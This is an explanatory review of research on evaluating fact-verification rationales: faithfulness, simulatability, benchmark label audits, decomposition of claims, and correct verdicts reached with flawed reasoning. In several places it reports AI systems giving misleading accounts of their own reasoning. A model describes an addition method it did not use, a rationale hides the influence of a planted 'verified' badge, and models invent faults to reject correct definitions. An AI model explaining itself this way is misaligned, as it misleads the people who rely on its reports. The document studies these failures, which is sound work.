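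The scores also don't rule out that the rationale affected the verdict when ClearCheck wrote one. A model can reach the same verdict with or without writing a rationale, and ClearCheck had practised both, so training on written reasoning may have improved its direct answers too. To learn whether a particular rationale influenced the verdict, researchers would have to change that rationale, as Devasier did. Seo and colleagues instead defend written reasoning because people can read it and find errors.

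### Using a rationale that did not cause the verdict

That defence holds even if something else caused the verdict. If a rationale is complete, logically coherent and valid at every step, an editor who wants to know whether the claim is true can check each step against the evidence. The argument is no weaker if the model wrote it after reaching the verdict.

Barez and colleagues describe an analysis of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Internally, the model partly used something like a lookup table for sums of numbers near these two. When asked how it got the answer, it said it added the digits and carried the one. That explanation is a sound way to show that the answer is 95, but it poorly describes what the model did.

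Barez and colleagues treat such shortcuts fairly mildly, as omissions that leave a rationale useful if someone validates it, but they call a rationale that hides the influence of a planted hint "actively misleading". That label is right for a developer who reads the rationale as a description of the verifier, but too harsh for an editor who reads it only as an argument about a bridge.

Although the rationale justified the first verdict, it gives a false idea of how the verifier will judge the next claim. A person who has read the argument from the war dates would expect the verifier to reject a claim that the Tarn Bridge opened in 1950. But if that claim also has a "verified" badge, the verifier will approve it.

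Explanations can still help with prediction. Researchers call this property simulatability, and *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses it as a measure of usefulness. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar questions, such as two patient profiles that differed in one or two details. Other models saw the answer to one question and predicted the answer to the other, with and without the explanation. If A₀ is their accuracy without it and A₁ their accuracy with it, the share of the possible improvement is:

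Normalised gain = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

If accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, for example, the gain is 25%, because errors fall by a quarter. The 18 models' explanations produced gains of 11.0% to 36.5%. A model's own explanations helped more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, so they seem to contain some information that the other models' explanations lack.

However, roughly 5% to 15% of explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course and killing four men or swerving and killing four women. It stayed on course, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve, again killing the men.

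The questions concerned health, business and moral dilemmas, so the gains may differ for fact verification. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful to how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when a model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. These highlights would help users make better decisions, although they reveal nothing about the model's reasoning.

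Anyone who needs to know how a verifier will treat other claims should therefore test it on them, for instance by removing the badge and running the same claim again. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) takes this approach to explanations of model behaviour in general. It measures the effects of editing the prompt, because an explanation can be compelling and still partly wrong.

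## What follows when all three criteria are met

If a verifier's rationale is complete, logically coherent and valid at every step, the verdict should be correct. A short proof supports this, but it assumes things about the claim and the evidence that the three criteria don't guarantee.

### The argument, premise by premise

Suppose a claim has the sub-claims h₁, h₂, …, hₙ. Let tᵢ be the correct finding on hᵢ, given the evidence, and vᵢ the verifier's finding. T is the correct verdict on the whole claim, V is the verifier's verdict, and f is the aggregation rule. The argument has three premises:

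1. The sub-claims capture the claim, so the rule turns correct findings into the correct verdict: T = f(t₁, …, tₙ).
2. The verifier judges every sub-claim correctly: vᵢ = tᵢ for each i.
3. The verifier's verdict follows from its findings by the same rule: V = f(v₁, …, vₙ).

V equals f(v₁, …, vₙ). Because each vᵢ equals tᵢ, V also equals f(t₁, …, tₙ), which is T. The verdict is therefore correct.

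Completeness provides only part of the first premise. Eliav and colleagues state the rest as an assumption, that a sentence is equivalent to a set of smaller facts joined by "and". Step validity provides the second premise, because valid steps that start from the evidence lead to correct findings. Logical coherence provides the third, as long as f is the right rule.

Different verdicts depend on different parts of that assumption. For "supported", the sub-claims must together contain everything in the claim. An invented sub-claim does no harm, because the verifier has found support for it too. For "refuted", the claim must entail the sub-claim that the evidence contradicts. Suppose the claim is about who designed the Tarn Bridge, and the verifier adds a sub-claim that Ada Lind was Norwegian. If the article describes her as Swedish, the verifier is correct that the article contradicts the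 sub-claim, but this doesn't refute the original claim.

"Not enough information" is harder to guarantee, because evidence can contradict a combination without contradicting any part of it. Suppose an article reports only that Lind designed no bridge that opened in 1931. This refutes the claim that the Tarn Bridge opened in 1931 and that Lind designed it. But either part could still be true on its own, so the usual rule gives "not enough information". This problem doesn't arise with two labels, because "refuted" and "not enough information" both count as "not supported".

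"Correct" in the proof also means only that the verdict is T, the one the evidence justifies, and that evidence may be false or one-sided. *SoK* argues that a sound verdict means little if retrieval systematically missed the evidence against it.

### Why a correct verdict proves none of the criteria

The argument doesn't work in reverse. The table shows all eight combinations of passing and failing the three criteria for the claim that the Tarn Bridge opened in 1931 and that Ada Lind designed it. The article gives 1931 but names Karl Moe as the designer, so the correct verdict is "not supported". To keep the criteria separate, step validity here covers only the findings, and coherence covers the inference from the findings to the verdict.

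| Complete? | Coherent? | Valid steps? | Findings in the rationale | Verdict | Verdict correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The year is right; Moe was the designer | Not supported | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | No | The year was 1913; Lind was the designer | Not supported | Yes |
| Yes | No | Yes | The year is right; Moe was the designer | Supported | No |
| Yes | No | No | The year is right; Lind was the designer | Not supported | Yes |
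| No | Yes | Yes | Moe was the designer | Not supported | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | The year was 1913 | Not supported | Yes |
| No | No | Yes | The year is right | Not supported | Yes |
| No | No | No | Lind was the designer | Not supported | Yes |

Seven of the eight rationales reach the correct verdict. Of those seven, four are incomplete, three are incoherent and four contain a false finding, so a correct verdict doesn't show that a rationale meets any of the criteria.

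The exception is a rationale that is complete and valid but incoherent, which cannot have a correct verdict. Its findings are right on every part, so applying the rule to them would give the correct verdict, and any verdict that doesn't follow from them must be wrong.

### Using the argument to find wrong labels

According to the proof, a rationale that meets all three criteria has a correct verdict if the premises hold. A benchmark label that differs from that verdict must then be wrong. Seo and colleagues used this reasoning to decide which labels people should re-examine. They treated a good rationale for the opposite verdict as a reason to doubt the label, not as proof of a mistake.

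The researchers began with examples from 14 benchmarks, which include summaries, answers to questions and scientific claims. A language model first removed statements that no one could check as written, such as "Employees have 52 days to accept." This eliminated about 42% of the examples. Another filter removed 3% for repeating the document too closely. After they balanced the two labels and deleted duplicates, 1,749 examples remained.

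GPT-4o, o3-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B then acted as verifiers. At least one disagreed with the reference label in about 40% of the examples. Three judges each assessed the rationales on one criterion, and an example went to human annotators only if all three approved. This left 344 examples, or 19.7% of the collection.

Five of the researchers served as annotators, with two assigned to each example. Each annotator judged whether the reasoning was correct and whether anything about it was debatable. When neither saw anything debatable, the example counted as mislabelled if both called the reasoning correct, and as a verifier error if both called it incorrect. After ruling out mistakes by the annotators, the researchers classed all other examples as ambiguous.

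| Result | Examples | Share of the 344 | Share of all 1,749 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 159 | 46.2% | 9.1% |
| Wrong reference label | 117 | 34.0% | 6.7% |
| Verifier error | 68 | 19.8% | 3.9% |

Among the 185 examples that the annotators could settle, the label was wrong in 63%. Approval by the three judges was therefore a good reason to re-examine a label, but not to change it automatically. Reversing all 344 labels would have corrected 117, made 68 correct ones wrong, and changed 159 for examples with no agreed answer.

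The procedure saved a lot of reading. Each example took about four minutes, so one person would need roughly 23 hours for the 344 examples and 117 hours for the whole collection.

Seo and colleagues corrected the 117 labels and moved the 159 ambiguous examples into a separate set, GrayFacts. The remaining 1,590 examples form a cleaner benchmark, ClearFacts. Most corrections must have changed "not attributable" to "attributable", because the number of "attributable" examples rose even without the ambiguous ones. The change was greatest in one set of news summaries, where "not attributable" examples fell from 47 to 21.

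### Errors the audit could not find

No one inspected the examples where all four verifiers agreed with the label, although the verifiers could all have made the same mistake as the original annotators. Seo and colleagues say preliminary experiments found few such errors. They also warn against applying the combined figure of 16% wrong or ambiguous labels to the original benchmarks, because they filtered and resampled the examples.

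Other researchers have found many errors of a kind that this procedure could miss. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) re-examined 500 summaries that an earlier dataset had labelled consistent with their sources. People reviewed possible errors suggested by a language model and found inconsistencies in 128 of the summaries. A verifier that overlooked the same details as the first annotators would have agreed with the wrong label, so the audit would not have selected the example.

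*A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) has the same limitation. It reviewed 46 disagreements between models and annotators and attributed a significant portion to annotator error, though models were at fault in most. It only speculated that errors are rare where models and annotators agree.

Label errors can be far more common than 6.7%. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) reports errors in about 42% of the examples from two datasets that pair sentences with logical formulas. Correcting them raised the measured accuracy of language models by 11 to 23 percentage points. Writing formulas is a different task from checking claims, so these figures don't estimate the error rate in fact-checking benchmarks.

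Seo and colleagues' audit could also have kept some wrong labels because of how annotators were instructed to judge reasoning. Seo and colleagues told them to mark reasoning as incorrect if it had a significant flaw, even when its conclusion was right. If both annotators did so and saw nothing debatable, the example counted as a verifier error and kept its original label. But flawed reasoning can lead to a correct verdict, as it does in six of the eight rationales in the table, so the verifier could have been right to disagree with the label.

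It is also unclear how much the three judges contributed. They rejected the rationales for roughly 350 of the disputed examples, which went into ClearFacts without a human check. If people had reviewed a sample of these examples, the researchers could have compared how often the label was wrong with and without the judges' approval.

### The effect on rankings

Correcting labels and removing ambiguous examples changed the verifiers' ranking. MiniCheck, a 7-billion-parameter verifier trained specifically for this task, fell from second to fifth. The table gives macro F1 for the five highest-ranked verifiers. The two whose names begin with R1 are smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

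| Verifier | Before the changes (rank) | ClearFacts (rank) | GrayFacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1) | 86.0 (1) | 26.7 |
| MiniCheck | 73.4 (2) | 81.2 (5) | 30.9 |
| o1 | 72.7 (3) | 85.4 (2) | 9.4 |
| R1-Qwen2.5 32B | 70.8 (4) | 82.9 (3) | 8.7 |
| R1-Llama3.3 70B | 69.7 (5) | 81.7 (4) | 11.1 |

Every score rose, but MiniCheck gained only 7.8 points, the least of the nine verifiers that Seo and colleagues ranked. OpenAI's o1 went from 0.7 points behind MiniCheck to 4.2 points ahead. Fourth and fifth place are only half a point apart, or about eight verdicts out of 1,590, so that difference means little.

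The scores on GrayFacts are so low that tossing a coin would score far higher than 9.4. Seo and colleagues suggest that benchmarks differ in how they label ambiguous cases, but the way the GrayFacts examples were selected may matter more. An example could enter GrayFacts only if one of four large language models had disagreed with its label, and similar models are likely to disagree with it too. This would also explain why the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B scored 13.5, above o1.

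The choice of which labels to recheck may also have influenced the ranking on ClearFacts. People might correct a wrong label if one of the four language models disagreed with it, but if only MiniCheck disagreed, the label stayed wrong and MiniCheck lost the point. Seo and colleagues left those four models out of the comparison to limit this bias, but related models remained, such as o1, which comes from the same developer as GPT-4o and o3-mini. The result still shows that label quality can change a ranking, though how far MiniCheck fell depends partly on how the researchers looked for errors.

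### Claims that are not lists of facts

The first premise fails most clearly for claims that contain "or". For the claim "Ada Lind or Karl Moe designed the Tarn Bridge", a verifier can correctly find that the article supports Moe and not Lind, then reject the claim under the usual rule that every part must be supported. It has checked everything, its findings are right, and its verdict follows from the rule. But the claim is true, because an "or" claim is true when at least one of its parts is true.

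*TRUST Agents* (2026) describes a system that writes a logical formula for each compound claim. If sub-claims are joined by "and", all of them must be true; if they are joined by "or", at least one must be. "Not" reverses a finding, and "if A, then B" is treated as "A is false or B is true". An uncertain finding on one sub-claim can make the whole verdict uncertain.

That last translation is standard in logic but often wrong for ordinary speech. It would make "If the Tarn Bridge opened in 1913, Ada Lind designed it" true simply because the bridge opened in 1931. When the system can't parse a formula, it takes a majority vote among the sub-claims, so it would approve a claim with two true sub-claims and one false one.

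An aggregation rule must also return a single answer. In *DeepFact* (2026), a sentence in a long research report takes the label of any part that is inconclusive or contradicted. That wording doesn't settle which label a sentence gets when one part is inconclusive and another is contradicted.

Counting findings works poorly for verdicts on a scale of truthfulness. *Generating Literal and Implied Subquestions to Fact-check Complex Claims* (2022) turned 50 claims into yes-or-no questions and tested whether combining the answers would show how true each claim was. One claim had two "yes" answers and two "no" answers, which produced "half-true", but the reference label was "barely true" because the questions weren't equally important. In a few other cases, a "yes" counted against the claim. For example, the claim might be that someone implied something, and the question might be whether they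 did not imply it.

A text can mislead even when the evidence supports each event in it. In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) built a benchmark of such texts from 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. GPT-4o-mini split each summary into events, and a program shuffled them. The model then wrote a new text in which the events happened in the shuffled order. In one original summary, a man is violent, a break-up follows, and the woman later goes out with someone else. The altered version puts the outing first, as if it had provoked the violence.

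The measure was the chance that a system scores a faithful text higher than an altered one, so guessing would give 50%. FactScore, which checks each fact separately, reached 50.45%, while GPT-4o-mini reached 64.23% by judging the whole text at once. The altered texts imply false sub-claims about order, such as "the violence came after the outing", which a list of events leaves out. Zheng and colleagues added a check on the order of events, which improved on the earlier fact-by-fact methods by more than 8%. This failure comes from the decomposition, as does the missing "because" in claims about causes, and a verifier can fix it by adding the missing relation to the list.

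Evidence from several documents creates a similar problem. *The Warrant Gap* describes "patchwork aggregation", in which each document supports one part of a claim but the documents don't describe the same event. One document might show who was present and another might show when something happened, with nothing to connect the two.

In the paper's experiments, judging the who, what, when, where, why and how of each claim separately often lowered accuracy. On 1,000 claims from FEVER, the accuracy of the language model Gemma 2 9B fell from 88.7% to 61.1%. It recovered to 78.7% when the model also compared the evidence with the full claim. That comparison tests the first premise directly, because it can reveal when the parts together no longer mean the same thing as the full claim.

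*Reasoning-CV* (2025) points out that correct findings on the sub-claims can't make up for a bad decomposition. A decomposition can also leave a verifier less certain than the original claim did. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) allows sub-claims to stay unresolved even when the whole claim is verifiable. It uses a language model to combine the findings and leaves a comparison with fixed rules to future work.

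The premise is safest for claims with a narrow, predictable form. *SoK* describes VeriFin, a system that compares financial claims with filed data and passes the arithmetic to a solver, a program that tests whether a set of formulas can all be true. VeriFin accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while the systems it was compared with accepted between 6 and 92. The solver's guarantee still covers only the formula it receives, so if the system translates a claim wrongly, the solver can produce a valid proof about a different claim.

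### Evidence that allows more than one answer

All three premises depend on each sub-claim having one correct finding. If the evidence reasonably allows two, careful verifiers can reach opposite verdicts without either making a clear mistake. Seo and colleagues sorted the 159 ambiguous examples into four main kinds.

| Kind of ambiguity | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual | 37.7% | The claim is about the photographer Terry Richardson, but the document gives only the surname |
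| Linguistic | 29.6% | The claim is that a betting company apologised for a tweet, but its spokesperson said it was a joke and "no offense was meant" |
| Knowledge | 20.1% | The reader must know that the phonetic symbol ɲ represents the Spanish ñ |
| Numerical | 10.1% | The claim gives an average weight of "around 198 pounds", and the document gives 197.9 |
| Other | 2.5% | – |

The proof fails in the betting company example because the text is ambiguous. One verifier could reason that the company expressed regret by explaining that it had meant no offence, and return "attributable". Another could reason that an explanation isn't an apology, and return "not attributable". Each rationale covers the word "apologised" and supports its own verdict, and the text doesn't show which reading is right.

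Some of the ambiguous examples look less difficult. Few readers would dispute that 197.9 is "around 198". An example could count as ambiguous if just one annotator saw something debatable, so GrayFacts may mix claims that really have two answers with claims that merely raised a doubt. Still, strong models also disagreed more often on GrayFacts. The verdicts of o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched on 69.2% of its examples, compared with 85.3% of those in ClearFacts.

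The human annotators also disagreed often. Their initial agreement was 52.4%, so the researchers reviewed the disputed answers to separate mistakes from real ambiguity. The main text describes 106 cases in which the annotators disagreed about the reasoning although neither found it debatable, and another 65 in which they agreed about the reasoning but not about whether it was debatable. But the appendix describes 65 revised annotations out of 106 cases, so it isn't clear how many answers changed.

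That agreement is low for people whose answers decide which labels are wrong, partly because every example selected was one on which a verifier and the original annotators had disagreed. The final agreement isn't fully independent evidence. The annotators saw a verifier's rationale before deciding, and their instructions encouraged them to consult ChatGPT, though not to trust it fully. A persuasive rationale could have led two people to the same mistake.

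Clearer instructions can remove some causes of disagreement. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) had annotators judge each claim as of a stated date, using only pages from 1,397 approved web domains. Their benchmark contains 1,913 claims from language models' answers to questions about misleading information on Japanese social media. The date matters because answers to 46% of the questions can change over time. For example, "Alice is the CEO of Company X" may be true in January 2025 and false a year later.

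Two further annotators labelled 50 of these claims again, and all three sets of labels agreed on 94% of them. This figure isn't directly comparable with 52.4%, because Niwa and colleagues gave the new annotators the passage behind the original judgement and sampled claims instead of choosing disputed ones. Their annotators also judged whether a claim was true, while Seo and colleagues' annotators judged a whole argument. But fixing the date and sources, as the benchmark does, makes the proof's assumption more realistic, because a changing fact or a choice between websites can no longer give the same claim two correct labels.

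### Judges who approve bad rationales

The proof requires rationales that really are complete, coherent and valid. The audit could use only the judges' opinions of whether they were, and all three judges had passed the rationales behind all 68 verifier errors.

In 32 of these errors (47.1%), the verifier overlooked details of the claim, a fault the completeness judge was meant to catch but seems to have missed. This is inferred from the audit's design, since Seo and colleagues classified the verifiers' errors, not the judges'. Some of the 32 may not be strict failures of completeness, because a verifier can mention a detail in its rationale and still misjudge its importance.

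The same reasoning applies to the other 36 errors, in which verifiers misread evidence, over-generalised or got numbers wrong. These are failures of step validity, so the judge for that criterion should have rejected them. None of the four error categories covers verdicts that contradict the verifier's own reasoning, and Eliav and colleagues found no failures of coherence in their manual check. Both findings suggest that coherence was the least troublesome criterion.

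The 68 cases don't give an error rate for the judges, because calculating one would require the total number of flawed rationales, including those the judges correctly rejected. People never examined the rejected rationales. Some may have been sound arguments against wrong labels, in which case the judges' mistakes left those labels in ClearFacts.

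## Correct verdicts with poor reasoning

The eight Tarn Bridge combinations show that a correct verdict can come with almost any failure of reasoning, but not how often this happens. To measure that, researchers have to score the verdict and the reasoning separately on the same outputs. The share of correct answers with invalid reasoning ranges from about four in five for a small model in 2024 to none in some samples from 2026. Most of these studies concern tasks close to fact verification rather than fact verification itself. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026), for example, looks for the same failure in models that check software for security flaws.

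### Yes-or-no questions in 2024

Kawabata and Sugawara (2024), in *Rationale-Aware Answer Verification by Pairwise Self-Evaluation*, tested Llama 2 7B, a small model that is now long out of date. The model answered questions from StrategyQA, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions that each require several facts, and wrote a rationale for each answer. GPT-4 then judged the rationales using facts supplied by the benchmark.

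The answer was correct in 59% of outputs, but GPT-4 found valid reasoning behind only 19% of those correct answers, or about 11% of all outputs. Guessing would get about half of such questions right, so many of the correct answers were probably luck.

GPT-4's judgements agreed reasonably well with the researchers' on 100 rationales, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.62 out of 1. The researchers also read 100 rationales that GPT-4 had rejected and found only three without errors. Of the rest, 46 had only logical errors, 15 only factual errors and 31 both.

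Answer accuracy also did not reflect an improvement in reasoning. Kawabata and Sugawara trained two versions of a model that picks the best of several solutions. One learned from solutions with correct answers, and the other from correct solutions whose rationales had also won a series of comparisons. When exactly one of five solutions had a valid rationale, the first version picked it 30% of the time and the second 39%, compared with 20% for a random choice. But their answer accuracy was almost equal, at 67.10% and 67.25%.

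### Choosing the right answer without finding the error

Newer models do much better, and researchers can check their reasoning more precisely by planting a known error. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, built 2,092 pairs of answers to questions on medicine, law, mathematics and other subjects. Each pair has one correct answer and one in which GPT-4o planted an error, which could be an invented fact, a reversed logical relation, an overstatement or a missing condition.

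Seven models each chose which answer was better and explained why in two to four sentences. When the choice was right, Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged whether the explanation identified the planted error. Saying only that one answer was "more accurate" didn't count.

Li and colleagues sampled 100 correct choices from each model. Claude judged that 78 of the 700 explanations did not identify the error. A human annotator read those 78 and thought ten did identify it, which leaves 68, or just under 10% of the explanations. The annotator could see Claude's decisions, so the two may have agreed more often than they otherwise would.

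The table gives the results on 245 harder pairs, where at least one of the seven models had chosen wrongly.

| Model | Correct choices whose explanation identifies the error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92% | 75–100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86% | 57–100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83% | 50–100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 75% | 25–100% |
| GPT-4o | 67% | 33–100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 46% | 23–77% |
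| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44% | 11–78% |

The intervals are too wide to support a ranking. The percentages also cover only correct choices, which flatters a model that seldom chooses correctly. GPT-4o-mini's 75% looks respectable, but its accuracy on these pairs was only about 27%. Li and colleagues therefore also report a combined measure:

Supported-correct rate = accuracy × share of correct choices with a supporting explanation

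This gives 20.3% for GPT-4o-mini and 76.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Correct and falsified definitions

In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026) tested models on 4,618 definitions from an international standard and a false version of each, made either by deleting a phrase or by replacing words with similar ones. The models judged both versions from their own knowledge alone.

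The researchers then read 200 explanations from each model, split equally between right and wrong verdicts on each kind of definition. The table shows how often the models gave the right verdict and how often their explanations for right verdicts were sound.

| Model | Correct definitions accepted | Sound explanation | False definitions rejected | Sound explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.6% | 80% | 63.0% | 88% |
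| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.8% | 98% | 94.4% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning on | 33.2% | 100% | 96.1% | 100% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 32.9% | 84% | 89.6% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.2% | 80% | 92.1% | 96% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning off | 16.3% | 84% | 96.2% | 88% |

GPT-5.2 rejected 96% of the false definitions whether or not it reasoned before answering. With reasoning on, all the sampled explanations for these rejections were sound. With reasoning off, 12% were unsound, so only about 85% of the false definitions received both the right verdict and a sound explanation.

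A model can also score high on false definitions by rejecting most definitions, correct or not. GPT-5.2 with reasoning off scored highest on false definitions but rejected 84% of the correct ones. When models rejected a correct definition, they usually invented a fault. The exception was GPT-5.2 with reasoning on, which made an accurate criticism but applied too strict a standard in 62% of its wrong rejections.

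A sound explanation can also come with a wrong verdict. The standard defines demand paging as a technique that moves pages of data from auxiliary storage to main storage only when they are needed. The false version leaves out "to main storage". Claude Opus 4.6 accepted it, but its explanation described pages being loaded "into main memory". The model had filled in the missing phrase and approved the completed definition instead of the one it was given.

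Such cases are debatable, because a definition can lose a phrase and still be good enough for many readers. Each percentage for explanations also comes from only 50 examples.

### *Beyond Verdicts* and 84 false health claims

When researchers plant an error, they know the reason for the right verdict, but a real claim can be wrong for several reasons. *Beyond Verdicts* (Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou, 2026) studies 84 false health claims that each misrepresent a real scientific study they cite. Each claim has a review from the fact-checking site HealthFeedback explaining why the study doesn't support it.

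GPT-5, Qwen3-32B and Claude Opus 4.7 each judged every claim three times as "correct", "incorrect" or "not enough information". They received selected passages, the full study or no evidence. The table shows how often they gave the expected verdict, "incorrect".

| Evidence and instructions | GPT-5 | Qwen3-32B | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence | 84.9% | 82.1% | 76.6% |
| Selected passages, short instructions | 42.5% | 31.7% | 34.5% |
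| Selected passages, detailed instructions | 69.0% | 77.0% | 48.0% |
| Full study, short instructions | 32.5% | 39.7% | 19.8% |
| Full study, detailed instructions | 74.6% | 73.4% | 44.6% |

GPT-5 had the highest verdict score in three of the five settings and Qwen in two, although Ghafoor and colleagues describe Qwen as the strongest model on verdicts. Claude had the lowest score in four settings. When given the full study and detailed instructions, Claude reached the same verdict on every claim in all three runs, so its low score in that setting wasn't due to random variation.

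All three models did best when given no evidence. Their training data may have included refutations of the claims, perhaps the HealthFeedback reviews, which are public. A correct verdict therefore doesn't show that a model found the misrepresentation in the study.

To examine the reasoning, the researchers used the setting with the full study and detailed instructions. They took one explanation for each claim that a model had correctly called "incorrect", and analysed it in five steps:

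1. GPT-5 turned the explanation into a graph by copying passages from it word for word. The graph links the claim to the study's context, its findings, a premise that explains the mismatch, and one of nine named fallacies. GPT-5 did the same for the expert review.
2. The researchers divided each graph into reasoning paths, one for each fallacy.
3. They compared the model's paths with the expert's. A match needed the same fallacy and similar content, with similarity scored from 0 to 5 by the three models under test.
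4. They checked whether the study supported each unmatched path. GPT-5 wrote five questions about each part of the path and answered them twice, once from the path and once from the study. A researcher compared the answers and rechecked any part for which they differed.
5. The three models scored the supported paths from 0 to 2 for relevance to the claim and for sufficiency, meaning that the path justifies the verdict if its contents are true. A path needed full marks on both.

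The researchers accepted a path if it matched an expert's or passed the last two steps.

| Result | GPT-5 | Qwen3-32B | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning paths | 158 | 127 | 84 |
| Matched an expert's path | 19.0% | 10.2% | 11.9% |
| Accepted without a match | 62.7% | 70.1% | 75.0% |
| **Total accepted** | **81.7%** | **80.3%** | **86.9%** |
| Rejected because the study didn't support it | 6.3% | 8.7% | 6.0% |
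| Rejected for weak relevance or sufficiency | 12.0% | 11.0% | 7.1% |

GPT-5 matched the experts most often, but most of the accepted reasoning from every model differed from theirs. In one case, about hydroxychloroquine, the expert identified only a hasty generalisation. The model identified both this and an omission of relevant evidence, and the second criticism passed every check.

Some paths may have failed to match only because they made the same point under a different fallacy name. The models agreed only moderately with each other on which fallacy a claim contained, with kappas from 0.43 to 0.51.

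Claude had the highest share of accepted reasoning, but this share covers only the claims it judged correctly. Multiplying it by Claude's verdict score, as Li and colleagues do, gives about 39%, compared with 61% for GPT-5 and 59% for Qwen. These figures are rough because one explanation can contain several paths, but they suggest that Claude gives a correct verdict with acceptable reasoning less often than the other two.

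The checks overlap with two of Seo and colleagues' criteria. The check for support from the study is part of step validity, and the check for sufficiency is close to logical coherence. The procedure does not test completeness, but completeness matters less when one failed part is enough to decide the verdict.

The study has several limits:

- **Only false claims.** A model that always answered "incorrect" would score 100%. The results on software definitions show that some models do lean heavily towards rejection.
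- **One annotator.** A single researcher extracted the expert explanations and checked support from the studies, knowing which model had written each path. The rechecks raised the share of Qwen's paths that counted as supported from 49.6% to 81.1%. Without them, its total acceptance could not have exceeded 59.8%.
- **No significance tests.** The difference between 80.3% and 86.9% may be due to chance.
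- **Possible exposure to the reviews.** GPT-5 and Claude may have seen the expert reviews in training, which would inflate their match rates. The researchers tried ten newer claims, and GPT-5's match rate was even higher there, at 64.7%, but ten claims are too few to settle the question.

### Similarity to a reference text

Many evaluations score a rationale by how closely it resembles one that an expert wrote. This is different from asking whether the rationale is complete, coherent and valid. Suppose the claim is that Ada Lind designed the Tarn Bridge. The article names Karl Moe as the designer, gives 1931 as the opening year, and mentions that Lind was born in 1920. The expert's rationale is "The article names Karl Moe as the designer, not Ada Lind." Two verifiers both answer "not supported":

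| Rationale | Similarity to the expert's | Quality of the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| The article names Ada Lind as the designer, not Karl Moe. | The same words in a different order | False, and contradicts the verdict |
| The bridge opened in 1931, when Lind was no more than 11 years old. | Few words in common | Valid, and supports the verdict |

A measure that counts shared words would give the first rationale a perfect score and the second a score near zero. A measure that compares meanings would catch the swapped names but would still penalise the second rationale for using a different argument.

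Evidence from another field also suggests that word overlap is a poor guide. *Lexara-RF* (2026) evaluates assistants that help people analyse data through conversation and charts. BLEU and ROUGE-L, which measure overlapping words and phrases, had correlations of only 0.18 and 0.24 with human ratings. BERTScore, which compares meanings, reached 0.46.

A looser comparison with an expert's reasoning can still let errors through. Ghafoor and colleagues counted two texts as similar if they scored at least 3 out of 5, but their scale allows a 3 when important information differs or when the texts take different positions on the same point. Reasoning paths that matched the expert's also skipped the check against the study, so a path could misreport a finding and still be accepted.

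Li and colleagues' test has the opposite weakness. It compares each explanation with the planted error and gives no credit for identifying a different one, even if that error is real. This is reasonable when the planted error is the only one, but GPT-4o could have introduced others by accident.

A reference is most useful as a guide for a knowledgeable judge. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, asked GPT-5.4 to predict rulings by the European Court of Human Rights in freedom-of-expression cases. Three senior law students compared its reasoning with the court's and rated how thoroughly it covered each of four legal steps. The average rating was 3.95 out of 5 with basic instructions and 4.45 with instructions from a legal expert. Accuracy was 82% with the basic instructions and 77% with the expert's, a difference of one case out of 22.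 Always predicting a violation would also have scored 77%, so accuracy was a poor measure of what the expert's instructions had improved.

The court's text helped the students notice what the model had left out. An expert's rationale can likewise help a judge notice what a fact verifier has left out, as long as the judge checks an unfamiliar argument instead of counting it as an error.

### When a label score is enough

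A label score is enough when people will use only the verdict and the labels are reliable. Seo and colleagues tested whether worked examples in the instructions would help language models verify claims. They could show, without needing to read the rationales, that nine examples raised macro F1 for 11 of 12 models on their cleaned benchmark. MiniCheck's fall in the ranking shows that clean labels are essential.

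Label scores can also be a rough guide to which models reason better. Across the seven models that Li and colleagues tested, accuracy correlated at 0.75 with the share of explanations that identified the planted error. *REFLEX* (2025) reports a similar pattern for variants of small fact-checking models. Their macro F1 correlated at 0.91 with the soundness of their explanations, as judged by ChatGPT, and at −0.85 with how misleading the explanations were. The correlation with misleadingness is less informative, because an explanation counts as misleading when it conflicts with the reference label, so a wrong verdict almost guarantees a bad score.

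These correlations apply to whole models, not to individual verdicts. In one group of variants in *REFLEX*, the average soundness score was 4.74 for explanations with correct verdicts and 4.67 for those with wrong ones. Either the reasoning was almost equally good, or ChatGPT's scores didn't capture the difference.

How often flawed reasoning leads to a correct answer depends on the type of answer too. Kawabata and Sugawara also used DROP, a benchmark of reading questions that require arithmetic, and argue that this rarely happens there. The likely reason is that DROP questions have far more possible answers than yes-or-no questions, which a wrong argument will often answer correctly. Fact verifiers choose from two to four labels, so their task is closer to answering yes-or-no questions.

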